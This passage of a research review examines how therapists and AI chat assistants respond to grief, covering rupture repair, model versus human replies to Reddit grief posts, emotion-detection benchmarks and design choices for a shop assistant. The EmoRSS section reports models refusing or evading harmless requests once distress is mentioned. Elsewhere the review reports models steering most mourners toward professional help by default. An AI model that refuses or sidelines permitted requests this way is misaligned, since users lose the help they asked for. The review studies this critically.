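| Exploring the rupture | Accept the client's self-protection | "It makes sense that you don't want to open this up today." |
| Exploring the rupture | Disclose one's own experience | "I notice I'm nervous about saying the wrong thing." |
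| Exploring the rupture | Clarify a misunderstanding | "I didn't mean that you ought to be feeling happy." |
| Linking to patterns | Connect the rupture to how the client relates to people | "You said you tell your brother it's fine when it isn't. Is that happening here?" |
| Acknowledging a contribution | Admit one's own part | "I asked for that list too soon." |
| Focusing on the task | Explain the task or the reason for it | "I hoped it would give you something to read on bad nights." |
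| Focusing on the task | Return to the work | "Shall we go back to what you were saying about the hospital?" |
| Focusing on the task | Change the task or goal | "Let's leave the list and talk about the funeral." |

Three other markers describe what the client does in a repair: explaining how the rupture felt, admitting their own part in it, and discussing a change of task.

Muran divides repair into two broad kinds. In immediate repair, the therapist deals with the problem so the work can continue, for example by clearing up a misunderstanding or changing the task. In expressive repair, the therapist and client explore the rupture itself, because it may reveal something about what the client wants and fears from other people.

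Muran gives an example of the expressive kind, based on a real session. A young woman arrived excited because the singer M.I.A. had made a rude gesture during the Super Bowl half-time show. Her therapist had not heard about it. She told him that he didn't care about the things that mattered to her, and when he tried to understand, she cut him off. After a silence, he admitted that he was hesitant to say anything. He noticed that she then became anxious and asked about it, and it emerged that she feared he would reject her for being angry. He acknowledged that he had disappointed her and later returned to that disappointment. She explained that he sometimes did not take her seriously enough.

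His first attempt at repair failed, and her anger turned into withdrawal within minutes. He would have missed the withdrawal if he had assumed the problem was over when she stopped complaining. A customer who complains about a cheerful reply and then writes "never mind" may also be withdrawing.

The 3RS counts explaining the reason for a task as a repair strategy, which seems to conflict with the 1996 findings. The therapists in those strained sessions explained their method repeatedly and apparently made things worse. Perhaps an explanation helps a client who is puzzled by a task, but not one who understands it and objects. Repetition probably matters too. The therapist who explains the list of memories once, and drops it if the client still dislikes it, doesn't put the client through what the woman with the unfaithful husband experienced.

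Using a repair strategy does not guarantee success either. Cirasola and colleagues describe a teenager who left therapy after seven sessions with the ruptures unresolved. Her therapist's most prominent repair strategy was asking for her thoughts and feelings, which averaged 3.71 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.29 for admitting his own part, 1.86 for changing the task and 1.43 for clearing up misunderstandings. In an interview she said that you can't have a relationship with therapists "because they just ask you questions", so his questions may have helped put her off. A single case can't prove this, but a model that answered every sign of hurt with "How does that make you feel?" would run the same risk.

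### Which response suits the moment

Most of the examples in the table would be wrong at some point in a session. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), in *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance*, asked therapists which moves suit the rupture itself and which should wait. First, 69 therapists described ruptures. Another 177 wrote down how they would respond, and the researchers worked out the strategies behind those responses. Finally, 134 peer-nominated experts from different schools of therapy rated how effective each strategy would be, with about 22 experts rating each situation.

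The experts agreed that in the session where the rupture happens, the therapist should validate the client's experience and explore what went wrong. They generally rated attempts to change the client as less effective at that point, including pointing out patterns in the client's thoughts, feelings or behaviour. They considered the same techniques effective in later sessions.

Their advice fits the 1996 sessions, where therapists tried to change clients' thoughts during a rupture. It also fits mourners' reports of being told too early to look on the bright side. But these are opinions about written situations, and the advice wasn't tested on clients. Most people in Lehman and colleagues' control group also knew what to say to a hypothetical mourner, and an expert who rates validation highly in a written situation might still argue with an angry client.

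Knowing how to respond to a rupture helps little if the therapist does not notice it. Boswell and colleagues propose training built around pairs of markers and responses, which they call "if this/then try that". If a client shows signs of a rupture, the therapist might set aside the treatment plan for a while, ask about the problem, validate the client's experience and accept at least part of the responsibility. Other markers include low motivation, a remark about the client's culture that the therapist has mishandled or ignored, and an alert that the client is not improving as expected.

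Trainees would learn to spot markers by coding recorded sessions with a system such as the 3RS, then practise the responses repeatedly and get feedback. Boswell and colleagues present each marker and its response as a short module that trainees can add to whatever therapy they already use.

The pairs resemble the exceptions a shop could add to "always be positive", and both have the weakness that a marker can be missed. The word "try" makes the pairs more flexible. The therapist watches how the client takes the response and can do something else if it fails, whereas "be positive unless the customer mentions a death" fixes the reply in advance. Boswell and colleagues also reject the idea that one response suits every client, or every instance of the same marker.

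They admit that the pairs are still rather coarse. Repair overall is associated with better outcomes, but there is little evidence on which strategy works for which kind of rupture. Muran et al. (2022), in *Renegotiating tasks or goals as rupture repair*, looked for a regular sequence of repair steps in two sessions from each of six cognitive behavioural cases. They found many of the expected steps, but the therapists combined them differently and in no consistent order. A company would therefore have little basis for scripting repair as a fixed routine of apology, question and explanation.

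Boswell and colleagues cite a more directly useful finding from work on cultural missteps in therapy. Clients do worse when a therapist does something potentially harmful and ignores it than when the therapist acknowledges it and tries to put it right. This finding, too, compares repaired mistakes with unrepaired ones, so it doesn't show that a repaired mistake is better than no mistake.

This research also does not show that manuals are bad for clients. Boswell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in outcome between therapies with and without a manual. Closer adherence to a manual is usually not associated with better or worse results. The harm in the 1996 study seems to have come from what therapists did in a minority of sessions, when clients were already objecting, and averages over all clients could easily hide it.

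### Grief therapy and chat assistants

These studies offer little direct evidence about bereavement. The clients in both of Castonguay's studies had depression. The 301 clients in Babl and colleagues' meta-analysis mostly had anxiety, depression or personality disorders, or had committed sex offences. Some of them had presumably lost someone close, but none of these researchers chose their clients for that reason. A study of the alliance in grief therapy would be more useful here than another study of depression, especially if it measured grief before every session, as Feeley and colleagues did with depression. Readers could then see whether the alliance or the improvement came first.

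Grief might change the results in either direction. Many mourners are practised at recognising empty comfort, and they may withdraw from a therapist faster than other clients do. They may also forgive a clumsy remark more easily, since the bereaved parents in Calderwood and Alberton's study knew that the people who hurt them meant well.

The therapists also had advantages that a shop's AI assistant lacks. Treatments in Babl and colleagues' studies averaged 26 sessions, so a therapist who misjudged a client had time to correct the mistake. The students in the 2004 trial trained for 8 to 18 months before they treated anyone. The therapist in the M.I.A. example could honestly disclose his own hesitation, but it is doubtful that a model could. Expressive repair is also worthwhile partly because clients can learn from it how to handle other relationships, which customers don't expect from a conversation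 about a purchase.

The mistake in the 1996 sessions carries over best to chat because it doesn't require a long relationship. A person says that something painful has happened, the helper answers with the prescribed method, the person objects, and the helper applies the method again. This can happen in four chat messages. Immediate repair also carries over more easily than expressive repair, since a misunderstanding or an ill-timed suggestion can be corrected in a sentence.

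Even among therapy clients, repair may not suit everyone. Zilcha-Mano and Muran propose that therapists assess at the first meeting how a person tends to handle ruptures in relationships. Repairing ruptures would then be the main work of therapy for some clients, an addition to another treatment for others, and left out for a third group. The proposal is untested, but a customer who has just lost their mother and has six more orders to cancel could reasonably want no repair work either.

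## Model and human replies to grief compared

A mourner may read only a chatbot's first reply, so it matters how often that reply goes wrong and whether a person would have written a better one.

### Replies to the same Reddit posts

Almajed and ALdayel, who coined the term "incongruent positivity", compared human and model replies to 745 Reddit posts. They took 379 posts from forums about grief and stress, which they call severe concerns, and 366 from forums where people ask for general or romantic advice, which they call mild. For each post, they kept the highest-ranked human reply and had Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, write another. Two trained annotators labelled each of the 1,490 replies as dismissive, minimising, unrealistic or none of these, without being told whether a person or the model had written it.

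| Label (% of replies) | Human, severe | Model, severe | Human, mild | Model, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 7.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Minimising | 26.8 | 33.0 | 56.8 | 19.4 |
| Unrealistic | 2.1 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 1.1 |
| None of these | 64.2 | 51.0 | 11.2 | 76.1 |

In reply to the severe posts, the model was dismissive more than twice as often as people were, and minimising somewhat more often. Nearly half of its replies had one of the three faults, compared with just over a third of the human replies. People did worse on the mild posts, where about nine in ten of their replies had a fault, compared with about one in four of the model's.

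The forums probably explain part of this reversal, because generic advice counts as minimising and people on an advice forum have asked for advice. On the grief and stress forums, roughly a third of the human replies described the writer's own similar experience, while almost none of the model's did. The bereaved people in Lehman and colleagues' study especially valued that kind of contact.

The model adjusted its manner somewhat. It told about half of the mild group that their troubles would pass, but almost never said this to the severe group. Even with this adjustment, its replies were dismissive or minimising almost half the time.

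### Percentages that do not add up

The text of Almajed and ALdayel's paper contradicts its chart, and the table above follows the chart. The text gives 15.4, 33.0, 0.5 and 20.0 percent for model replies to severe posts, which total only 68.9 percent. The version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference has the same error. In its chart, however, the four bars for each group total about 100 percent when read in the order of the legend. On that reading, 51.0 percent of model replies to severe posts had no fault, and 20.0 percent is the share of human replies to mild posts that were unrealistic.

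The appendix supports the chart: it gives 64.16 percent for human replies to severe posts with no fault, while the text gives 76.1 percent. It also reports that the human "none" rate differed between mild and severe posts with *p* < 10⁻⁵⁰. A difference between 11.2 and 64.2 percent would produce a *p*-value that small, but the text's difference between 64.2 and 76.1 percent would not.

The text makes the same kind of mistake with a second comparison. Annotators read both replies to each post and chose the one that gave more emotional relief, meaning comfort as opposed to practical solutions. The text's figures for severe posts total 84.2 percent because three of the four belong to the mild group. The chart gives these:

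| Which reply gave more relief (% of posts) | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| The human one | 50.1 | 1.6 |
| The model's | 33.8 | 65.8 |
| Both equally | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Neither | 9.8 | 21.3 |

This correction changes the finding a good deal. The chart shows that the model gave more relief than the best-liked human reply on the page in a third of severe cases. The text puts the figure at only 1.6 percent, which would make the model almost useless to anyone in distress. The abstract's claim that models are more prone to unrealistic positivity also needs qualifying, since people wrote more unrealistic replies than the model in both groups.

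Almajed and ALdayel let annotators give a reply more than one label, yet every column totals about 100 percent. Either very few replies received more than one label, or the percentages are shares of labels rather than replies.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The two annotators agreed well about mild posts and poorly about severe ones. Almajed and ALdayel measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

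*κ* = (*p*(observed) − *p*(chance)) / (1 − *p*(chance))

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for the positivity labels averaged 0.88 on mild posts and 0.31 on severe ones. On severe posts, it was slightly lower for model replies (0.28) than for human replies (0.34). Agreement about relief was higher, at 0.96 on mild posts and 0.57 on severe ones.

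Almajed and ALdayel attribute the low figure to real ambiguity in judging replies to people in great distress. This is plausible, since mourners disagree about what comforts them, but it means the labels are least reliable in the group that includes grief. Their significance tests compare severe posts with mild ones, not human replies with the model's. A rough test of that second comparison, using the published percentages for severe posts, gives *p* ≈ 0.0002 for dismissive replies and about 0.06 for minimising ones, so only the difference in dismissive replies looks clearly larger than chance. Neither test corrects for unreliable labels, and nobody asked the posters what they thought of the replies.

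The severe group also mixes grief with ordinary stress, and the paper gives no separate figures for the two, so the 15.4 percent figure does not measure how often models dismiss grief. The paper's published examples of each fault concern homework, burnout, and a failed test, and none involves a death.

Llama 3.2 1B is also far smaller than the models behind most commercial assistants, so its error rate may be a poor guide to theirs. The study measured the model's default disposition, with no instruction to be positive, and an "always be positive" rule could have made the replies worse.

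### Training on emotional replies

Almajed and ALdayel also tested whether training on emotional support would help. They fine-tuned two somewhat larger models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on replies from an existing collection of online mental health support. They used two sets of 1,047 replies, one showing strong emotional reactions to the person seeking help and the other showing little or none.

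Training on the emotional set seemed to make the replies worse. Afterwards, Mistral minimised in 62.1 percent of its replies to mild posts, and Llama in 53.4 percent of its replies to severe ones. After training on the unemotional set, 58.4 percent of Mistral's replies to mild posts and 54.2 percent of Llama's replies to severe ones had no fault. This would fit the warmth experiments, in which a kinder style came with unwanted habits.

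However, software labelled these replies. Almajed and ALdayel had trained a classifier on the human labels by combining two language models, DeBERTa and MentalBERT. They scored it by F1, which for each label combines precision (how many of the replies it flagged deserved the label) with recall (how many of the deserving replies it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1, averaged over the four labels, was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. That was the best score of any method tested, but the classifier's individual errors are more worrying than the average. It labelled 88.9 percent of the non-minimising replies as minimising. It also labelled 91.7 percent of the faulty replies as having no fault, which was possible because it could give one reply several labels. It missed 60 percent of the dismissive replies and half of the unrealistic ones.

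A classifier that labels most replies both minimising and acceptable can't show which training was better. Almajed and ALdayel also report that fewer than 5 percent of replies were dismissive after either kind of training, but the classifier may have missed dismissive replies. The fine-tuning result is a hypothesis worth testing again with human annotators.

### People comforting a simulated mourner

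Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 American adults to comfort an AI model that played someone in trouble. One character, Dan, is a teacher whose father died the week before, and who regrets not answering his father's last call. In his background story, friends say that time heals all wounds, but Dan needs someone to acknowledge how hard it is. The other scenarios were a mother's cancer diagnosis and three problems at work. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes each, for a total of 2,904.

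The researchers split the participants' messages into 29,520 sentences and used software to find recurring themes in them, 128 for personal troubles and 128 for work. They then sorted the themes into three kinds of empathy (sharing a feeling, showing understanding and expressing concern) and a fourth category, misattuned replies, which made up 22 percent of messages. For personal troubles, the misattuned category has three branches:

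| Branch | Typical themes |
|---|---|
| Advice-giving | Stay strong; keep a positive outlook; take it one day at a time; carry on with life |
| Dismissing emotions | Don't feel guilty; it will take time; what the dead person would have wanted |
| Self-oriented | I have been through something similar |

Much of this matches what mourners complain about, but the boundaries are debatable. The taxonomy classifies "Everything will be okay" and the assurance that things improve with time as expressions of concern, not as misattuned. But the background story for the cancer scenario gives "Everything will be okay" as an example of what the daughter does not need to hear, and Almajed and ALdayel would probably have called the phrase unrealistic. The taxonomy therefore undercounts misplaced cheer. It may also be too strict about shared experience, which Almajed and ALdayel treat as a way of connecting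 with someone.

The trial also tested whether people could learn to respond better. Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned participants to no training, two short videos, written feedback from an AI coach after each of the first two conversations, or both the videos and the feedback. GPT-4o scored each conversation for three good habits (inviting the person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding) and subtracted its scores for the three misattuned habits. Compared with no training, the videos raised this net score by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26.

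The videos are the closest thing in the trial to a test of a tone rule. In one, a communication expert explains that most people comfort their friends badly because they think the goal is to cheer them up, and advises viewers to be with the friend as they are. The two videos last a minute and a half in total, and they reduced dismissive replies by 0.31 standard deviations and advice by 0.56. A brief explanation of what comfort is for changed what people wrote, and stating a purpose might similarly improve the shop's instruction to its assistant. But the second video also listed helpful things to say, so the explanation can't be credited with the full effect, and the result may not apply to language models.

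Participants' scores on questionnaires about how empathetic they are explained less than half a percent of the variation in how well they did. After their conversations, 87 percent said they had shown understanding quite a bit or very much, but by GPT-4o's ratings only 9 percent had. A model is a questionable judge of empathy, so 150 people also compared pairs of conversations. They chose the conversation GPT-4o had scored higher at about the rate of chance when the scores differed by one point, 73 percent of the time when the gap was five points, and 93 percent when it was ten.

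### Models in the same task

Kumar and colleagues then had four models do the comforting, in 100 conversations each, and compared the themes in their replies with those in a random sample of human conversations:

| Theme (% of all themes) | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 10.8 | 24.2 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Providing reassurance | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
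| Advice-giving | 18.9 | 23.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| Dismissing emotions | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

These models dismissed feelings about a third as often as people did and validated them two to three times as often. They gave reassurance, which includes "everything will be okay", about as often as people did. GPT-4o gave its own conversations the lowest average score of the four, so it was not simply favouring its own style.

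The models had some help from their system prompt, which included instructions to be concise and "emotionally responsive", nearly the opposite of the shop's rule. Only a fifth of the conversations were about Dan's father, and another model played Dan.

The models' replies were also much alike. For each message, the researchers found the most similar message in another conversation from the same scenario and scored how different the two were, starting from 0 for identical messages. Random human conversations averaged about 0.44 and the models about 0.2. A mourner reading one reply would not notice the similarity, but someone who turned to a chatbot every evening might come to hear "that sounds incredibly hard" as a formula.

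### Why people can prefer AI replies

When judges do not know who wrote a reply, they often rate models as more empathic than the average person. Kumar and colleagues cite half a dozen papers in support of this. It can be true alongside the finding that a model was dismissive twice as often as people on Reddit, although the two seem to conflict.

Almajed and ALdayel's annotators, who also judged blind, overwhelmingly preferred the model's replies when the post was mild but preferred the human replies when it was severe. A study that mostly used posts about everyday troubles would have found the model's replies better.

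The human writers differ too. The Reddit replies were the ones that readers of a grief or stress forum had ranked highest, and many of their writers had been through something similar. Kumar and colleagues' participants were paid strangers writing under a time limit. A capable model can easily write better replies than the average stranger but worse ones than a fellow mourner. The models differ at least as much, since Llama 3.2 1B is far smaller than the four in the later comparison.

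A preference rate is also an average, so it can hide bad replies. Suppose a model writes 100 condolences, of which 85 are better than a typical person's and 15 ignore the death. It would win most blind comparisons and still be dismissive about twice as often as the people on Reddit were. A company that looked only at the win rate would not know it had hurt 15 customers.

Most chatbot users also know they are talking to software. Kumar and colleagues note that people feel less heard and supported once they learn an empathic message came from an AI, even when the words are comparable. Blind ratings therefore measure the quality of the wording and probably overstate how much it would comfort a customer of the shop. The wording still matters, because the customer with the cardigan would notice being ignored whoever wrote the message.

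### Do models send mourners to treatment?

A model can avoid cheerfulness and still follow another blanket rule. Anthropic's example of a bad rule was to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested what 41 models recommend in 19 mental health cases. Seventeen described a recognised condition. The other two were controls in which the person probably needed no treatment. One person had lost a spouse three weeks earlier and was crying, sleeping badly and eating little, but still managing from day to day. The other was settling into a stressful new job.

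The researchers wrote each case in the words of a clinician, a relative and the person concerned. They followed it with either an open question ("What would you recommend for me?") or one about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. With three runs of every prompt, they collected 35,055 replies. The answers to the open question looked like this:

| | Bereavement | New-job stress | All 19 cases |
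|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that advise seeing a professional | 79.4% | 53.1% | 86.6% |
| Average number of treatments or resources recommended | 5.0 | 1.6 | 11.8 |

Four in five replies about ordinary grief suggested professional help, not far below the average for cases that were mostly genuine disorders. Even the person already settling into a job got this advice more than half the time. The models seem to give it more by default than because of the details of each case. They may well have given it even more often when the mourner was the one asking, since across all cases they gave it to 95 percent of relatives and patients but only 66 percent of clinicians.

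But the measure is crude. The model that did the counting found such advice in 85 percent of a test sample, while human coders found it in 74 percent. The coders also agreed poorly with each other (an alpha of 0.39, on a scale similar to kappa). The model may have counted sensible advice to a new widow, such as "See your doctor if you still can't sleep in a month," the same as a recommendation to start therapy now.

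The recommended treatments were fairly restrained. Flathers and colleagues found that 54 percent of replies to the open and therapy questions recommended supportive psychotherapy, a general form of talking and listening. When 29 of the models rated options for this case from −3 to +3, they gave supportive psychotherapy +2.8, but they also gave "no psychotherapy" +1.8. Complicated grief therapy, which is meant for grief that does not ease, was recommended in 27 percent of replies. Of the 246 replies that mentioned it, 211 either made it conditional on the grief persisting or said that it was not needed now. The count of 211 came from a keyword search that missed some cases, such as a reply in which Claude Opus 4.6 told a clinician that no formal psychotherapy was needed at this point.

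The models rarely recommended an app for grief unless the prompt asked about apps, in which case they usually named one. They recommended the meditation app Calm in 84 percent of replies about the bereaved person when the prompt asked about apps, but in 1.1 percent when it asked the open question.

So the models do not generally treat a newly bereaved person as ill, but they still direct most of them to a professional, which is more than most bereaved people need. Whether that hurts depends on how a model phrases it, including whether the referral follows a kind sentence or replaces one, and Flathers and colleagues did not score tone. They also used single messages from people who had asked for a recommendation, with no system prompt. The customer with the cardigan asked only to cancel an order, so the study's results cannot show whether a shop's assistant would reply with a grief counsellor's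 number.

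## Recognising when a cheerful default should yield

An assistant must notice from the conversation that someone may have died before it can drop its cheerful tone for a mourner. The way the user brings up the loss affects both how hard it is to notice and what reply would suit them.

### Four ways a loss can come up

| How the loss comes up | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | "My mum died on Sunday and I don't know what to do with myself." | A reply about the loss |
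| Mentioned in passing | "Please cancel the cardigan. It was for my mum's birthday and she died on Sunday." | One plain sentence of sympathy, then the task |
| Implied | "We won't be needing the cot any more." | The task in a quiet tone, with no guess at the reason |
| Unwelcome as a topic | "My mum died. Please just cancel it, I don't want to talk about it." | The task in a quiet tone, and nothing more about the death |

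A loss is easiest to detect when the user's message is directly about the death. The user has chosen to talk about it, so the reply can be longer and more person-centred.

The customer with the cardigan gives the death as a reason but asks for a cancellation, so one sentence of sympathy before the refund is enough.

An implied loss is harder to recognise because the words fit other explanations. A customer who writes "my husband always dealt with the broadband" may be widowed or divorced, or her husband may have had a stroke. "It'll be a year on Friday" could refer to a death or a wedding. The model can't determine which explanation is correct, but it can write a reply that fits all of them. "I've cancelled the cot, and your refund should arrive by Thursday" is appropriate both for parents who have lost a baby and for parents whose neighbour has given them a cot.

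Better detection of grief doesn't help when the loss is already certain but the user doesn't want to discuss it. Few people say they don't want to discuss a death as plainly as the customer in the table. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), 21 American chatbot users described when they wanted empathy and when they didn't. One had asked a chatbot how to handle grief after his father died, and a reply without empathy would have upset him. But when he asked for a quick answer to something else in the same chat, the chatbot stayed empathetic, which he found out of place. Most participants wanted little empathy while looking up facts or getting work done. The study recruited only people who had already found a chatbot empathetic, so the interviews leave out people who never do.

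A model should therefore be able to remember a death without mentioning it again. Usually, it only needs the memory to avoid sounding jolly in later replies.

### When sympathy replaces the answer

Users also dislike sympathy in place of help. One participant in *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how users perceive empathy in long conversations with AI, said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful".

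*EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how models respond to a loss mentioned in a task request. The researchers took 512 requests from four collections used to test when models refuse, and put a first-person statement of distress before each, leaving the request itself unchanged. With the statement added, the share of harmless requests that got no substantive answer rose from 5.7 to 22.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, but only from 18.2 to 21.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the example they print, the model reassures the user and ignores the question.

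Both models are small, the distress was general and not about a death, and a request to cancel an order is less likely to trigger a refusal than the requests in these collections. Still, the result suggests that a company that teaches its assistant to spot distress also needs to check that the assistant still cancels the order.

*Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* found that clinicians left emotional cues in patients' written messages unanswered more often than earlier research on face-to-face visits would suggest. The researchers think the number of messages is partly to blame, and they saw little sign of deliberate neglect.

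### How well models read hidden and changing feelings

The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) noted evidence that models handle openly stated emotion well and implied emotion less well. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*. They wrote 480 test items in both English and Chinese and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In English, GPT-5 identified 60.3 percent of apparent emotions but only 31.9 percent of hidden ones. Gemini had the best English score on hidden emotions, at 38.3 percent.

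The gap was much smaller in Chinese, where GPT-5 fell only from 66.9 to 57.6 percent. Some of the difficulty in English may therefore come from the wording of the items or from how people express feelings in each language. In one item that shows the typical mistake, a junior employee answers a dismissive senior colleague with "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled this as grievance, but the right answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. A shop's AI assistant that made the same mistake could treat an irritated customer as a hurt one.

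These models date from 2025, but newer ones also struggle when they have to follow a real person's feelings through a conversation. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 American adults hold 200 conversations with AI models on topics such as money and friends. The participants marked where their mood shifted, choosing from 20 emotions. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversations turn by turn and predicted these marks. The best model scored 0.278 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gave partial credit for similar emotions.

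That figure is hard to interpret alone. Marking was optional, so a model could lose points because a participant hadn't bothered to mark a feeling, and the researchers give no human score for comparison. The differences between groups are more useful, because the models were less accurate with some of the people for whom a cheerful reply would be riskiest. They averaged 0.195 for people whose mood got worse during the conversation, compared with 0.287 for those whose mood improved, and 0.202 for participants with a mental health diagnosis, compared with 0.310 for those without one.

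A model may still write a decent reply to a feeling it can't identify. In Lv and colleagues' study, Kimi K2 identified only 23.3 percent of hidden emotions in English, yet judges ranked it first of the nine models for its emotional conversations. GPT-5 came eighth, partly because it tended to offer a brief validation and then a list of solutions. The shop's assistant only needs to notice that someone may have died, which is a narrower task than any in these tests and doesn't require telling sadness from loneliness.

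However, the tense of a message can mislead a model. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) examined how models judge the distress in people's posts about their well-being. The models relied on striking phrases such as "lost all hope", even when the rest of the post suggested that the writer was only venting. When someone described distress in the past tense, or as something now resolved, the models tended to rate the post as showing no distress. A widow who writes calmly about the winter her husband died could get the same rating, even though the past tense would alert a human reader.

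### Grief in crisis counselling

The largest of these grief datasets comes from Crisis Text Line, an American service where trained volunteers support people by text message. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,478 of its conversations that volunteers had tagged as about grief. All the texters identified as Black or African American. To protect the texters' privacy, the researchers used only models that could run on their own computers.

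Each model had to choose one of 37 emotions for a message. The researchers compared the choices with human labels on 493 messages, then merged the 37 emotions into broader groups and scored the models again:

| Accuracy (%) | 37 emotions | 7 basic emotions | Positive, negative or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 3.5 | 27.0 | 58.2 |
| MentalBERT | 14.6 | 41.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.9 | 64.5 | 81.3 |
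| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.9 | 66.7 | 84.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.8 | 68.2 | 84.4 |

The right-hand column overstates how well the models did. On that scale, 23 of the 37 emotions count as negative, so random guessing would reach 58.2 percent only if roughly nine in ten test messages were negative. A program that called every message negative would then have scored about 90 percent, more than any of the models. The middle column is better evidence that the models had picked up something about the texters' feelings.

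Gong and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B to track changes in emotion. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84.1 percent of the time and positive 14.9 percent of the time. About 91 percent of conversations began with a negative message, while 71 percent ended with a positive one. If these figures are right, one message is a poor guide to a whole conversation.

But these results depend on how the researchers sorted the emotions, and for this step the researchers used a different scale from the one in the table. On this scale, "hopeful" is positive, where it was neutral on the first. "Longing" is also positive, although longing for the dead person is the core symptom of prolonged grief disorder. The 84.2 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how many conversations ended well. An assistant that used this scale to decide when to be cheerful could respond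 cheerfully to "I long for my mum".

The model also misread some African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. When one texter wrote that she felt alone and that her son was about the only person who understood her pain, the model labelled the message "hopeful" because it mentioned an understanding son. Gong and colleagues warn that the model's labels for such messages are probably unreliable. Age may cause similar problems. *Extraction of Texters' Explicit Emotion Expressions in Crisis Conversations* (Buda, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) found distinct patterns of emotional expression by age across 338,924 crisis conversations. A company would need to test its detector separately on different groups of customers.

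### Classifier, instruction, judgement or question

A company that wants its assistant to recognise a loss has four main options.

**A separate classifier** first estimates whether the message calls for sympathy. If so, the software switches to a gentler instruction or a different model, much as OpenAI routes conversations that show signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier for patients' written questions. Two people labelled 1,296 questions according to whether a doctor's answer should express warmth or concern. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on these labels, which took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

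RoBERTa scored an F1 of 0.92, averaged over the two answers (applicable or not). OpenAI's much larger reasoning model o1, which got only a definition and no training, scored 0.40, below the 0.47 expected from random guessing. Presumably, o1 gave most questions the same answer.

However, the researchers trained and tested RoBERTa only on questions where both people agreed, which left out 315 of the 1,296. Many of the disputed questions involved implied distress. One of the researchers reviewed 50 such cases and found either reading reasonable in more than half. This fits the low agreement among Almajed and ALdayel's annotators on severe posts. A classifier like this might catch "she died on Sunday" almost every time but be little use when distress is only implied, as in the cot example.

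Classifiers can also be too sensitive. Using the researchers' written criteria, GPT-4o flagged 100 questions about symptoms as needing sympathy when the human labellers had not. In 44 percent of a sample of 25, it had overreacted to vivid but minor complaints, such as a numb lip after dental work. In another 40 percent, it was right, and the labellers, who had no medical training, had missed how serious the illness was.

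**A conditional instruction** takes less work, because the shop only adds a line to the system prompt. But the line misses losses that its wording doesn't cover, and it can affect replies it wasn't meant for, for example by adding sympathy to an answer about a parcel. In *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of medical advice, physicians averaged 0.09 explicit statements of support per reply, and a model without special instructions averaged 0.43. Instructing the model to use a narrative style raised its average to 1.99.

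Developers can also replace one blanket rule with another. *Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts to the user's detected emotion. The prompt for generating its replies includes the instruction to "always acknowledge and address the user's emotions explicitly and warmly". The prompt also sensibly forbids ignoring the user's question, but a model that followed it would still offer condolences to the customer who had asked not to talk about their loss.

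A model can judge for itself when to drop a cheerful tone, without a fixed list of triggers. One of the prompts in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of safety with distressed and deluded users, makes the model read the whole conversation before it replies. The model rates the user's distress as none, mild or moderate and its own confidence as high or low, and gives reasons for both. A model that reasons like this can work out from context that a user who mentions their mother and says "died" is talking about their phone.

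A model can also reach the wrong answer through its reasoning, for instance by giving too much weight to one dramatic phrase. Lubrano and colleagues found that asking models for their reasoning didn't improve the overall scores of most models. Nor did giving them the user's mood and psychological profile, which suggests that collecting more private information about customers would do little good. A shop manager also can't adjust a model's judgement as easily as a classifier's threshold.

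Asking the user seems the most respectful option, and some of Cao and colleagues' participants wanted settings for how much empathy a chatbot shows or which subjects it avoids. But a setting only helps someone who chose it before they needed it, and a question in the moment can hurt. In a test conversation from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 replied kindly to a user writing as a bereaved father, then asked how he and his partner were coping together. He answered that the question made him feel he was supposed to make it about the two of them, when he "just wanted someone to say I lost him too."

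It would be even worse for a shop to ask why a customer no longer needs a cot. Parents who had lost a baby would have to explain their loss to a machine, and other customers would find the question intrusive. A question about the order itself, such as whether to cancel the matching mattress, is safer and may save the customer from having to send a second message.

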